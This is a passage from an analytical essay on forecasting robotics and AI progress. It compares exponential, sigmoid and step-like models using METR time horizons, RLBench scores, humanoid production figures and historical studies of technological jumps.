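Researchers at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, already measure exponential growth for software. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes humans, that an AI model completes with a 50% success rate. Leading models at the time had a horizon of around 110 minutes, and the figure had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

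In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* applied the idea to other fields, including robot manipulation and driving. For most fields it used this curve, with an allowance for lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × log₂(h/t)))

Here, t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50%. With β at 0.6, roughly the average for METR's software tasks, a model with a 10-minute horizon would succeed on about 35% of 20-minute tasks and 23% of 40-minute tasks.

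Where METR had results for separate tasks or difficulty levels, it estimated both h and β from them. Many benchmarks publish only one overall percentage, which is not enough to determine two unknowns. For these, METR assumed β was 0.6 and searched for the h that would produce the published score. It then fitted a trend through the models that had set new records.

On software, mathematics and science questions, models had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes or more, doubling every two to six months. Horizons for using a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at similar rates. METR concluded that progress was not clearly slower than exponential in any domain. It suggested that horizons might reach days or weeks within five years, even in domains where AI could then replace people for only seconds or minutes.

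Tesla's driver assistance system, Full Self-Driving, made the slowest progress. Its horizon grew by about 0.6 doublings a year, or one doubling every 20 months. METR took the average distance between disengagements, when the driver takes over, from a website that combines surveys with data from two tracking apps. It gave city and highway miles equal weight and converted distance to time at 30 mph in cities and 60 mph on highways. It then multiplied the average time by 0.69, because if the risk of disengagement is constant, a car has a 50% chance of driving that fraction of the average time without one. An average of 100 minutes between disengagements would give a horizon of 69 minutes.

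This is the comparison's only evidence from machines working in the physical world, and it has several weaknesses. Drivers may switch the system on only where they trust it. METR also thinks that Waymo is probably far ahead of Tesla, but Waymo doesn't publish the necessary data. Readers of *Cross-domain time horizon*, a preliminary version of the comparison, objected that a weaker competitor's record is weak evidence of the best that is possible. That version also estimated that Tesla's system had improved sixfold in three years, whereas the later rate of 0.6 doublings a year implies an improvement of about three and a half times.

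A 50% horizon is a poor guide to how reliably a robot works. On the curve with β at 0.6, a robot with a one-hour horizon would reach 99% success only on tasks that take a person about 18 seconds. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that measuring 99% horizons would require many more tasks, and very short ones. METR expects 99% horizons to follow a similar trend, since the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at very similar rates.

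### Testing the robotics estimate

METR's only evidence about manipulation comes from the 18 RLBench tasks described in the previous section. METR charted a horizon for RLBench but did not discuss it in its written findings. The estimate is weak because the robots are simulated, METR had no timings of people doing the tasks, and it had to assume the value of β.

METR used the lengths of the benchmark's demonstrations in place of human timings. The demonstrations show a simulated arm doing the task, and a person working by hand might be much faster. If people were faster by the same factor on every task, all the horizons would shrink by that factor but the doubling time would stay the same.

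The choice of β affects both the horizon and its growth. The table applies METR's formula to RLBench's best scores from 2022 (about 48%) and January 2026 (89.4%) with three values of β, treating all tasks as equally long for simplicity.

| Assumed β | Horizon at a score of 89.4% | Doublings since 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 138 times the task length | 7.4 |
| 0.6 | 12 times the task length | 3.7 |
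| 1.2 | 3.4 times the task length | 1.8 |

The RLBench horizon doubled about once a year under METR's value for how strongly task length predicts difficulty. Halving that value would make the horizon double twice as often, from the same test results. The horizon is also much longer than the RLBench tasks, so it describes tasks that the benchmark does not contain. METR warns that its method can produce large errors when the horizon is far from the typical task length, and proposes using results for individual RLBench tasks to check how strongly length predicts difficulty.

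Task length probably does not predict difficulty well in manipulation. Pushing a tube into a narrow hole takes a person very little time but requires accuracy that many robots lack. On RoboDojo, three of the four leading models succeeded more often on long-horizon tasks than on precision tasks. METR similarly found that questions about longer videos were hardly any harder for AI models, and left those results out of its main comparison.

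METR gives further reasons for caution about this kind of extrapolation. Benchmark tasks usually take few resources to run and score, which makes them easier to train for than real work. Researchers may also build benchmarks in fields where they expect progress soon, so a survey of benchmarks could miss fields where progress has stalled. METR also had few examples of fields with very short horizons, so it couldn't tell whether such fields tend to catch up or stagnate. This matters a lot for robotics, where many tasks are short.

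METR has not published a later robotics estimate. Its updates have focused on software, where METR (2026) found that the doubling time since 2019 was still seven months when measured on a larger set of tasks. By May 2026, some models were so capable that METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. METR fits an exponential to the software results because it sees no sign of a slowdown, and because the early part of an S-curve gives almost no information about its ceiling. These are sensible reasons to leave a ceiling out of the fit, but they don't show that no ceiling exists.

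### Robot production

The most striking exponential growth in robotics is in production. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, an Epoch AI report by Denain and Rivière (2026), estimates how many robots of each type manufacturers made in 2025 and how fast production had been growing.

| Type | Made in 2025 | Doubling time, 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | about 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | about 81,000 | 10 months |
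| Drones | about 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots (mostly vacuum cleaners) | about 33 million | 3.5 years |
| Robotic arms | about 570,000 | 8 years |

Continuing the trend would give about 75 million humanoids in 2031. Denain and Rivière consider this very speculative. Going from a few hundred robots to a few thousand is much easier than going from 500,000 to a million. They also call the current base "anomalous" because most buyers want humanoids for research or marketing.

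A shortage of reducers could also slow growth. A humanoid needs 20 to 40 of these precision gearboxes, which let a small motor move a heavy limb. The world's entire current supply would be enough for only about 500,000 humanoids a year. Humanoid production would reach that level after five more doublings, or two and a half years at the 2025 pace. But suppliers can expand, and Denain and Rivière expect existing plans to provide enough reducers for 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by 2030.

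Growth has stayed fast in 2026. ITHome's *Counterpoint: Global Humanoid Shipments Passed 16,000 in Q3* (2026) reports that the market research firm Counterpoint counted more than 38,000 humanoids shipped in the first nine months. If shipments doubled every six months, they would rise from 16,000 in 2025 to 64,000 in 2026. To reach that total, fourth-quarter shipments would have to be about 60% higher than third-quarter shipments, so growth may have slowed a little, although the two organisations may count humanoids differently.

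These numbers measure demand and manufacturing capacity, and either can rise without robots becoming more skilled. Counterpoint attributes most of the recent growth to reception, guiding and similar work in places such as theme parks and shops, while factory and warehouse projects are mostly still trials. A robot that greets visitors needs little skill with its hands. Chinese makers of four-legged robots charge over 90% less than Boston Dynamics, which also helps to explain why production has grown so quickly. Robotic arms, which do far more industrial work than humanoids, have the slowest growth in the table. Skill can also improve without new robots, since a software update can enable an existing one to do a new task.

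Production still matters to the compounding loop because more robots can collect more data, but the benefit depends on what the robots do. A robot that greets visitors gets little practice at handling objects, whereas the Chinese company Galbot keeps improving its control software with data from its robots' work in shops.

A second loop could begin if robots took over most of the work of making robots. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a rough research note, estimates that the number of robots could then double in about a year, compared with six years for the most recent doubling. American manufacturers' buildings and machines are worth about twice what the manufacturers produce in a year, so one of its calculations starts with equipment taking about two years to produce its own value. Forethought shortens this because AI could manage factories better and run them day and night.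 It also expects robots to become cheaper as production grows, so growth might be faster than exponential, with the growth rate itself doubling after every one to five doublings in robot numbers.

Denain and Rivière mostly leave this second loop out of their estimates because it needs large numbers of capable robots to start. A very small piece of it already exists, since the parts that Almond's robot learned to smooth in four days are spacers for the robot itself.

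## The case that progress will level off

Every process of growth eventually runs short of something. An epidemic spreads exponentially while nearly everyone can still catch the disease, then slows as fewer people remain to infect. Robotics has several candidates for a limit of this kind:

- Training data, because robots have no ready-made equivalent of the text on the internet.
- Touch, because cameras alone cannot show how firmly a gripper is holding something.
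- Motors and heat, because a motor that pushes hard for long overheats, while a bigger motor makes the arm heavier.
- Rare situations, because a robot may need thousands of hours of work to meet an unusual problem even once.

Any of these could turn an exponential into a sigmoid. It is much harder to tell from past progress whether one of them is already slowing robotics down, or when one will.

### Why early data cannot locate the ceiling

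The usual formula for an S-curve is the logistic function:

y = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t0)))

Here y is the quantity at time t, K is the ceiling and r is the early growth rate. The time t0 is the inflection point, when y reaches half of K and its yearly gains start to shrink. Long before t0, the 1 in the denominator is too small to matter, and the formula is almost the same as the exponential K × e^(r(t − t0)). Dividing the logistic by this matching exponential gives:

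ratio = 1 / (1 + e^(r(t − t0))) = 1 − y/K

The logistic curve falls below the exponential by a percentage equal to the share of the ceiling that the quantity has already reached. It is 5% below the exponential at 5% of the ceiling and 20% below at 20%.

The table shows an invented quantity that starts at about 1 and at first doubles every year, with three assumptions about its ceiling.

| Year | No ceiling | Ceiling of 1,000 | Ceiling of 100 |
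|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 4 | 4.0 | 3.8 |
| 4 | 16 | 15.7 | 13.8 |
| 6 | 64 | 60 | 39 |
| 8 | 256 | 204 | 72 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 | 91 |

The highest and lowest figures differ by about 4% in year 2 and by a factor of 11 by year 10. No robot test described so far could reliably detect a 4% difference.

Even when the bend has begun, small errors have a huge effect on the estimated ceiling. Suppose a measure of robot ability runs 10, 18 and 30 in three successive years. Only one logistic curve passes through those points, and its ceiling is 90. Changing the third measurement slightly gives very different answers:

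| Third measurement | Ceiling of the fitted curve |
|---|---|
| 28 | 51 |
| 30 | 90 |
| 32 | 522 |
| 33 | none |

If the third-year value is 33, growth from the second year to the third is slightly faster than growth from the first to the second, so no logistic curve fits. METR did not fit a logistic curve to its software results partly because small differences in early data can produce "wildly different asymptotes" (ceilings). More measurements average out some of the noise, but they help much less if they all come from the early part of the curve.

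An error in the estimated ceiling affects the timing of a slowdown less than its height. The inflection point comes when the exponential that matches early growth reaches the ceiling, K, so doubling K delays it by one early doubling time. If something doubles every six months, a twofold error in the ceiling moves the inflection point by only six months. But a 1,000-fold error moves it by about ten doublings, which is five years at that pace and nearly 17 years if each doubling takes 20 months.

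### Scores that have to flatten

Success rates cannot exceed 100%, but they can be converted into odds, which have no upper limit. Odds are the number of successes for each failure. A success rate p corresponds to odds of p/(1 − p), so 50% is odds of 1, 90% is odds of 9 and 99% is odds of 99.

If a robot's odds of success double every year from a starting success rate of 10%, its success rates will be 10%, 18%, 31%, 47%, 64%, 78%, 88% and 93%. The yearly gain in percentage points grows, peaks and then shrinks, even though the odds keep doubling. A success rate follows a logistic sigmoid with K set to 100% exactly when its odds grow exponentially at a steady rate, because the logistic formula then gives odds of e^(r(t − t0)).

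RLBench's top score rose from about 48% in 2022 to 89.4% in January 2026, which raised the odds of success about ninefold, from 0.92 to 8.4. The latest record raised the odds by 28%, although it beat the previous record of 86.8% by only 2.6 points. Adding the same 2.6 points to a score of 48% would have raised the odds by 11%, so the small gain in points doesn't by itself show that progress is slowing.

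Odds can also be converted to METR's time horizon. In METR's formula, the natural logarithm of the odds equals β × log₂(h/t), where h is the horizon and t is the task length. A ninefold rise in the odds adds about 2.2 to the logarithm. If all the tasks are equally long, dividing 2.2 by 0.6, the value METR assumes for β, gives the previous section's 3.7 doublings of the horizon.

This conversion removes one false sign of levelling off, but it does not prove that ability is still growing at the same rate, because the first and last scores give only an average rate of growth. Odds can also flatten for reasons unrelated to the robot. If a fault made one of RLBench's 18 tasks impossible, a robot that always succeeded at the other 17 would score 94.4%, and its odds of success could never exceed 17 to 1.

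A convincing case for a ceiling therefore needs a quantity with no built-in maximum, measured over several years. Robotics has hardly any such data, but software has METR's time horizons, and researchers have already looked for a ceiling in them.

### The sigmoid that software outgrew

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fits a logistic curve to METR's horizons for 15 leading models released between 2019 and November 2025. It puts the inflection point at 6 June 2025, which would mean growth was already slowing when the paper was published in February 2026.

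Ge and colleagues' sigmoid passed closer to the data than METR's exponential. Its mean squared error was 27, compared with 340, or typical errors of about 5 and 18 minutes. But the comparison is biased towards the sigmoid, which has three adjustable constants while an exponential has two. Ge and colleagues also chose those constants to minimise errors in minutes. On that scale, missing one new model's horizon by half an hour matters far more than getting every early model's horizon wrong by a factor of ten, because the early horizons were a few minutes or less. METR fitted the logarithms of the horizons, so a 20% error counted equally at any length. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is not fair.

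Ge and colleagues built a second model on the theory that a language model's ability is the product of two parts, the base model and its training in step-by-step reasoning, each of which follows its own sigmoid. The fit put the inflection point for base models in November 2024 and the one for reasoning in June 2026. The resulting forecast stayed close to METR's trend until about July 2026 and then levelled off. They said that this was not a rigorous forecast and that continued exponential growth was plausible. They aimed to show that a plateau also fitted the data, and that sustaining exponential growth would probably require another breakthrough as large as reasoning.

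Ge and colleagues do not give a ceiling for the simple sigmoid, but one can estimate it, because a logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point. OpenAI released one model before June 2025 and another after it. The table gives the horizons of these two models and two later Anthropic models, on METR's original tasks and on the revised set it introduced in early 2026.

| Model | Released | Horizon, original tasks | Horizon, revised tasks |
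|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | 1.6 hours | 2.0 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2.3 hours | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.8 hours | 5.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | not measured | about 12 hours |

Doubling the first two rows gives a ceiling of roughly 3 to 4.6 hours on the original tasks, or 4 to 7 hours on the revised ones. Claude Opus 4.5 was already slightly above the range on the original tasks. METR had published that model's result in December 2025, but it is not among the 15 models that Ge and colleagues used. The 95% interval for Opus 4.5 ran from under 2 hours to 21 hours, so its result does not rule out the sigmoid.

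METR added Claude Opus 4.6 about two weeks after the date on the paper. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives an interval of 5 to 66 hours for its time horizon, so the true figure could still have been below the ceiling. By November that was no longer plausible. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on a new and harder set of tasks, with a doubling time of about 3.6 months. The new tasks make the exact figure hard to compare with earlier ones, but METR's previous revision changed no model's estimate by more than 57%, and 27 hours is about four times the top of the range for the ceiling. The plateau that the second model had forecast for July had not appeared either.

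METR's original exponential did better than the sigmoid, but it was also too low. Ajeya Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) notes that the trend from 2019 to 2025 implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. Cotra had guessed 24 hours, partly because recent growth looked faster, and began to suspect that this was too low as well when Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February. Forecasters who correctly chose an exponential still had to decide which years to fit it to.

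The growth rate is more certain than the horizons. METR had treated the time people need for each task as exactly known, so *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the results with that uncertainty included. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version. A systematic error in the human timings, however, could move all the horizons up or down by a factor of 2.3. Such an error would not support a plateau, because it would move the ceiling by the same factor. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR's harder tasks went to more skilled people, a possible bias that ErnestScribbler could not test.

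### Software outside the benchmark

The exponential describes tasks with clear instructions and answers that a computer can check. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

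In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that progress on real work is much slower than METR's benchmark suggests. Using internal figures from OpenAI and Google, he estimates that models reach 80% success on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Extrapolations from the benchmark give task lengths 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. He also finds that the task length for 80% success at OpenAI grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than those extrapolations predicted.

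The same company's data can also show rapid growth. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that between March and October, estimated success rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. On tasks of four to eight hours it rose from 13% to 35%. Drawing METR's curve through the two results for each month gives very different trends at different standards of reliability:

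| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

This calculation is rough, because it fits a curve to only two points and the 80% horizons are much shorter than the tasks they come from. The October figure does match Naam's 16 minutes, though. The two trends separate because agents' success rate rose a lot on the longest tasks but only slightly on easy ones, which flattened the curve.

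The same trials might show exponential growth in what robots can sometimes do and a plateau in what they can do dependably. METR's benchmark has not shown this split, but if it is real, it matters even more for robots, because a factory usually needs a success rate far above 80%.

### Knowing that growth will slow is not knowing when

In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander accepts that every exponential eventually becomes a sigmoid. But he objects to people using this fact to dismiss forecasts about the next few years, because it only guarantees that growth will stop at some point. He gives examples of forecasters who repeatedly predicted a leveling off that did not come, such as the United Nations for falling birth rates and energy forecasters for new solar installations. His leading example is the paper by Ge and colleagues.

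These examples show that forecasters sometimes predict a slowdown too early, but not how often. Alexander chose them because the forecasters were wrong. A fair test would collect many exponential trends, including ones that flattened when predicted, and count how often predictions of imminent slowing came true.

He thinks the best forecasts come from understanding what drives the trend. An epidemiologist can predict the peak of an epidemic from how fast the disease spreads and how many people can still catch it. An engineer can similarly work out roughly how fast a given type of jet engine could ever fly. For a trend that nobody understands, Alexander recommends Lindy's Law, the rule of thumb that a process will probably last about as long again as it already has. In the version he uses, a trend that has lasted a years has this chance of lasting at least s more:

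P = a / (a + s)

Alexander dates the current era of AI progress to 2019, so it was seven years old in 2026. That age gives an even chance that it will last another seven years and a 22% chance that it will end within two. He admits that he does not know what the underlying probability distribution would mean for AI.

For robots, the chance that the trend will end soon depends on when it began. If rapid progress in manipulation started in 2022, it has a 33% chance of ending within two years. The chance is 20% if it started in 2018, when Google's robot researchers were turning to reinforcement learning. Neither date is obviously right, because there is no long, consistent data series from which to identify the start.

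Lindy's Law also assumes that the observer comes across the trend at a random point in its life. Alexander illustrates this with a passer-by who finds a sign showing how long ago a geyser last erupted. But many people became interested in forecasting robotics because robots had suddenly improved, so they did not start at a random point. A sigmoid rises fastest at its midpoint, so a trend that has just attracted attention may be closer to slowing down than the rule implies.

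Alexander's demand for a model of what drives the trend is more useful than Lindy's Law itself. He argues that anyone who predicts that AI will never reach some level should either provide such a model or explain why they are not using the law. Ge and colleagues had a partial model, but left open whether another breakthrough would come. A more specific forecast, in *METR time horizons now 10x year* (2026), is that growth in software horizons will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of developers' spending on computing power. The reasoning is sensible, since a company can multiply a small budget by ten far more easily than a large one. The slowdown had not appeared by November, when the doubling time of 3.6 months still meant a tenfold increase a year, but the forecast also covers 2027.

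### What remains of the argument for robots

The failure of the sigmoid model for software is good evidence against estimating a ceiling from a few years of data, but much weaker evidence that robotics is far from a ceiling, because the forces that kept software improving may be weaker in robotics. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that several measures of AI ability sped up around when the first reasoning models appeared in 2024. It cautions that the speed-up may not extend to work whose results are hard to check. A physical robot can attempt a task only as fast as its arms can move, while a computer can check a program in seconds and try again thousands of times.

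A sigmoid forecast for robots is strongest when it is based on an estimate of a particular limit. For example, Denain and Rivière estimated that the planned supply of gearboxes would allow 1.5 to 3 million humanoids to be built in 2030. If that were a fixed annual ceiling and production followed a logistic curve from its 2025 level and growth rate, production would reach its inflection point in late 2028 at the lower figure and in spring 2029 at the higher one. In 2025 it would have been only about 1% below a pure exponential, too little to notice in the production figures. The forecast comes from counting gearboxes, so it would change if suppliers built more factories or engineers designed humanoids that needed fewer gearboxes.

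There is no comparable count for skill. Nobody knows how many hours of data a robot needs before further hours stop helping, or how many kinds of rare failure exist. Among measures without a built-in maximum, laundry-folding speed comes closest to a visible plateau, having barely risen since 2022. But motors and cameras may not have been what limited it. Companies spent those years trying to make folding robots reliable enough to sell, and a customer whose robot works all night may not care much about its speed.

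Many of the limits engineers have identified are also specific to one robot design. Physical Intelligence's gripper was too wide to fit into the sleeve of a dress shirt, which no amount of training could have fixed, but a narrower gripper would remove that limit.

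## The case that progress comes in steps

Ways of programming or training robots may have limits, as robot designs do. People who think robotics advances in steps expect each new method to bring quick gains, then very little more until a better one replaces it. Folding speed, which jumped in 2022 and has barely risen since, fits this pattern.

If progress generally comes in steps, a smooth curve wrongly shows steady progress in past years when there was almost none. It is also misleading about the next few years, when the most likely outcomes are almost no change or a very large one. Possible jumps in robotics include walking learned in simulation, large-scale pretraining and perhaps a future gain from general AI models. These are too few to test the idea, so most of the evidence comes from other technologies.

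### Lamps, monitors and batteries

Business scholars have often assumed that a technology's performance follows an S-curve. In 2005, the marketing researchers Sood and Tellis tested this on 14 technologies in four markets and instead found long flat periods broken by sudden improvements. Their later work gives the example of gas-discharge lamps, which stagnated while arc-discharge lamps improved every few years and overtook them. After almost 20 years, a large improvement put gas-discharge lamps back in front.

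Sood, James and colleagues (2012), in *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation*, turned this finding into a forecasting model called Step And Wait. They recorded the best performance of any product on sale each year, using one measure per market, such as lumens per watt for lamps. They tested the model on 25 technologies in six markets: outdoor lighting, computer memory, monitors, printers, data transfer and car batteries.

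One part of the model estimates how long a technology will take to improve next, and the other estimates the size of that improvement. Both combine the technology's own history with the histories of the other technologies. The forecast stays flat until the expected wait is over, jumps by the expected amount, and then stays flat again. The estimates vary widely between technologies. Incandescent lamps improved by about 12% every 20 years, LCD monitors by about 65% every 3.3 years, and data transfer over metal cables by a factor of 12 every five years.

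Sood and colleagues then hid the last five years of each technology's record and compared the model's forecasts with those of several rival models. The table gives the median errors, converted from logarithms to percentages, so 22% means a typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.22. The second column is for forecasts that also used information such as the technology's age and the number of competing technologies.

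| Forecast | Error from past performance alone | Error with extra information |
|---|---|---|
| Step And Wait | 22% | 14% |
| No change | 27% | not applicable |
| Logistic curve | 31% | 36% |
| Exponential | 57% | 35% |

Predicting no change did almost as well as Step And Wait without the extra information, and better than the exponential. Many of the technologies probably didn't change during those five years, since Step And Wait's error rounds to zero for five of them. Step And Wait did much worse on technologies that changed a lot. Even with the extra information, the exponential was off by more than 65% on seven technologies, and Step And Wait was further off on six of those seven. Both missed the performance of LED lamps by a factor of about four. So Step And Wait's good average came largely from periods of little change, and it was not much help in predicting jumps.

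The data may also exaggerate the steps. A company that improves a prototype every month but releases one product a year will appear to advance once a year. Public robot results have the same problem, because outsiders see only the versions that companies choose to show. Sood and colleagues acknowledge that their model does not allow for minor improvements between steps, and that they had no data on research spending or prices.

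### How rare the largest jumps are

The research group AI Impacts looked for much bigger jumps in 38 trends, from the height of buildings to the speed of crossing the Atlantic (Grace, 2020, *Discontinuous progress in history*). It measured each jump in years of progress at the previous rate. Ten events produced jumps of more than a century and clearly broke with the earlier trend. Such jumps occurred about once per thousand years in each trend, but on average they accounted for 14% of a trend's total progress.

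These figures probably overstate how common jumps are. AI Impacts mostly studied cases that already looked likely to contain one, as its *Discontinuous progress investigation* explains. The size of a jump also depends on the curve the researcher expected progress to follow. The steamship Great Eastern was about 400 years ahead of its time if ship sizes were growing linearly or exponentially. But the sizes of earlier warships fit an accelerating curve better, and on that curve the Great Eastern was only 11 to 13 years early.

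In *a prior for technological discontinuities*, Sempere tried to avoid the selection problem by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list. Sempere judged, mostly from their Wikipedia articles, that 12 had gone through a big jump. Excluding printing, the first jump came an average of 88 years after 1750 or after the technology began, whichever was later. This implies a chance of about 1% a year for technologies that jump at all. The estimate rests on one person's judgement, and Sempere suspected that an interest in jumps had led to some false positives.

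A jump in one measure can come from gradual progress in another. Aeroplanes got faster year by year after 1903, but could not fly across the Atlantic until their range reached about 1,600 miles. The first non-stop crossing, in 1919, was about four times as fast as the best ocean liner. The transatlantic speed record therefore jumped even though aeroplane speeds had risen gradually. Robot sales could behave the same way. If laundries will buy only a robot that can work a whole shift without help, steady gains in reliability might barely affect sales for years, then send them up suddenly once robots can do that.

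Grace also found that jumps often came with faster growth. Fifteen of the 38 trends had a sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of these at least one such change coincided with a jump. She calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If the pattern holds, a forecaster who has just seen a jump should not assume the plateau that the simplest step-like model implies.

### Why steps can look smooth from a distance

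A series of S-curves can look like an exponential over a long enough period. Suppose a new method of controlling robots appears every ten years, and each has a ceiling ten times higher than the last: 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000. Each follows the logistic formula from the previous section with r equal to 1, and reaches half its ceiling in year 5, 15, 25 or 35. The record, meaning the best score any method has reached so far, is about 10 in year 10, 99 in year 20, 993 in year 30 and 9,933 in year 40, which is almost exactly a tenfold rise every decade.

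The years in between look very different:

| Year | Second method | Third method | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 99 | 7 | 99 |
| 21 | 100 | 18 | 100 |
| 22 | 100 | 47 | 100 |
| 23 | 100 | 119 | 119 |
| 24 | 100 | 269 | 269 |
| 25 | 100 | 500 | 500 |
| 26 | 100 | 731 | 731 |
| 28 | 100 | 953 | 953 |
| 30 | 100 | 993 | 993 |

The record hardly moves until year 22 because the third method is still catching up with the second. Someone who tracked the methods separately would see the third improving rapidly, well before it set a record.

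Recent growth is a poor guide to later progress here. In year 22, extending the previous two years' growth gives a forecast of about 100 for year 24, but the record that year is 269. In year 25, the same method gives about 2,100 for year 27, but the record is 881. Forecasts based on the long-run rate of tenfold per decade are closer both times, at 158 and 792.

But the long-run rate predicts progress only because, in the example, a better method arrives every ten years. If the fourth method arrived late, the record would stay near 1,000, and no one could have predicted the delay from the first 30 years of data. Methods can also arrive faster or bring larger gains over time. *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* tracked the best performance of any technology at each date and found that doubling times shrank in every trend it studied. Robotics has had too few changes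 of method to show whether they come at regular intervals.

### Forecasting jumps that arrive at random

The simplest step-like forecast treats jumps as random events with a constant average rate. If λ is the average number of jumps per year, the chance of at least one in the next t years is:

P = 1 − e^(−λt)

At 0.3 jumps a year, the chance of at least one in two years is 1 − e^(−0.6), or about 45%. The average wait for a jump is 3.3 years. Because the rate is constant, a robot ability stuck for five years is no more likely to jump next year than one stuck for five months.

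Most of the uncertainty is in the jump rate λ, which depends heavily on what counts as a jump. LCD monitors had about 0.3 improvements a year in the Step And Wait study, while the largest jumps in AI Impacts' study were 300 times rarer.

| Jumps per year | Chance within 2 years | Within 5 years | Within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 (AI Impacts' largest jumps) | 0.2% | 0.5% | 1% |
| 0.01 (Sempere's big jumps) | 2% | 5% | 10% |
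| 0.3 (LCD monitor improvements) | 45% | 78% | 95% |

Even with an agreed definition of a jump, there have been few in robotics to count. Suppose a forecaster counts three in the past ten years, which suggests a rate of 0.3 per year. The 95% confidence interval for that rate is about 0.06 to 0.88, so the chance of a jump within two years could be from 12% to 83%.

The formula also leaves out the size of the jumps. Suppose each jump makes the longest job a robot can finish five times longer. At 0.3 jumps a year, there is a 55% chance that this length will be unchanged after two years, a 33% chance that it will have grown fivefold, and a 12% chance that it will have grown at least 25-fold. A smooth exponential with the same long-run growth predicts a 2.6-fold increase, which is impossible in this model. A company deciding whether to build a factory around next year's robots would do better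 to plan for each outcome separately.

More investment might raise the rate of jumps. If doubling research spending doubled λ to 0.6, the chance of a jump within two years would rise to 70%. Nuclear weapons came from a project that cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars, and Sempere attributes radar's rapid progress in the Second World War to massive state funding of parallel projects. But more money can also pay for many teams to try the same idea. Sood and colleagues found that technologies with more rivals in the same market tended to improve in smaller steps with longer waits, possibly because the rivals split the available money and researchers.

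Sempere notes that estimates like these might apply only while humans do the research, and coding agents have already begun to write and repair robot routines.

### Starting from the difficulty of the task

Ege Erdil, a former researcher at Epoch AI, gives another reason to distrust smooth curves in *What AI can currently do is not the story* (2025). He accepts that extrapolation is often more reliable for tasks that AI can already do to some minimal standard, but argues that there is no useful trend to extend where AI fails almost completely. He says that robotics lacks good benchmarks, and that even if it had them, a straight line through the very low scores might put success decades or centuries away. He would start by estimating the task's difficulty from how the human brain manages it, how much training data exists and the resources needed to score attempts.

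Erdil supports this with cases in which forecasters assumed that future AI would be a better version of current AI. For example, AI researcher Andrew Ng's 2016 table of what AI could and could not do included neither programming nor mathematics, which had both become prominent AI abilities by 2025. Such examples show that extrapolation can miss new abilities, but Erdil does not count how often forecasts based on task difficulty have failed.

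He also makes a rough calculation for tasks that the brain can do. To match it, developers would need:

- about 10^15 operations per second to run the model
- about 10^24 operations to train it
- as much data as a person takes in while growing up
- a learning algorithm as good as the brain's

Erdil thinks developers already have everything they need for most tasks except the algorithm. He estimates that evolution used at most 10^45 operations to find the brain's algorithm, while AI developers had used between 10^26 and 10^30 in total. That leaves 15 to 19 tenfold increases in which developers might find a good enough algorithm. If they are equally likely to find it in each, a 1,000-fold increase by 2030 has a 16% to 20% chance of success. He halves the upper figure to allow for errors in the model, then argues that the true chance is significantly higher than 10% because extra computing power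 can make up for a worse algorithm. The answer depends largely on the range of 15 to 19 increases, and he spread the probability evenly across it because he had no good way to narrow it down.

Erdil expects AI to reach human level first in tasks where it has plenty of data and humans have no especially efficient algorithm, such as scientific reasoning. Movement and perception, which robots depend on, should come later because evolution has given people very good algorithms for them. But if progress comes in steps, robots' poor scores today would still be a weak reason to expect a long wait.

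Erdil's data requirement is a person's life up to age 30, which he puts at about a billion seconds, or 278,000 hours. Generalist already has more than that, with 500,000 hours of recordings, but its robots are still far less dexterous than a 30-year-old. Either the learning algorithms are much worse than the brain's, or an hour of recordings contains much less useful information than an hour of living, perhaps because recordings often leave out touch. The calculation also covers only brains, so it doesn't predict when motors and grippers will be good enough.

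### Small gains between the jumps

People who favour an exponential model can accept that jumps happen. Their reply is that many small improvements accumulate between them, so the overall trend remains predictable. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested this on the costs of 53 technologies with the following model:

y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

Here y is the logarithm of the cost, μ is its average yearly change and n is a random shock. Shocks are permanent, so an unusually good year lowers all later costs, and forecasts become less certain further into the future. Farmer and Lafond repeatedly chose a past date, made a forecast from the data available then, and compared it with what happened. Some trends broke, but not often or severely enough to make forecasting useless. Using the forecast errors across all the technologies, they estimated a roughly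 5% chance that solar panels would be no cheaper in 2030 than in 2013.

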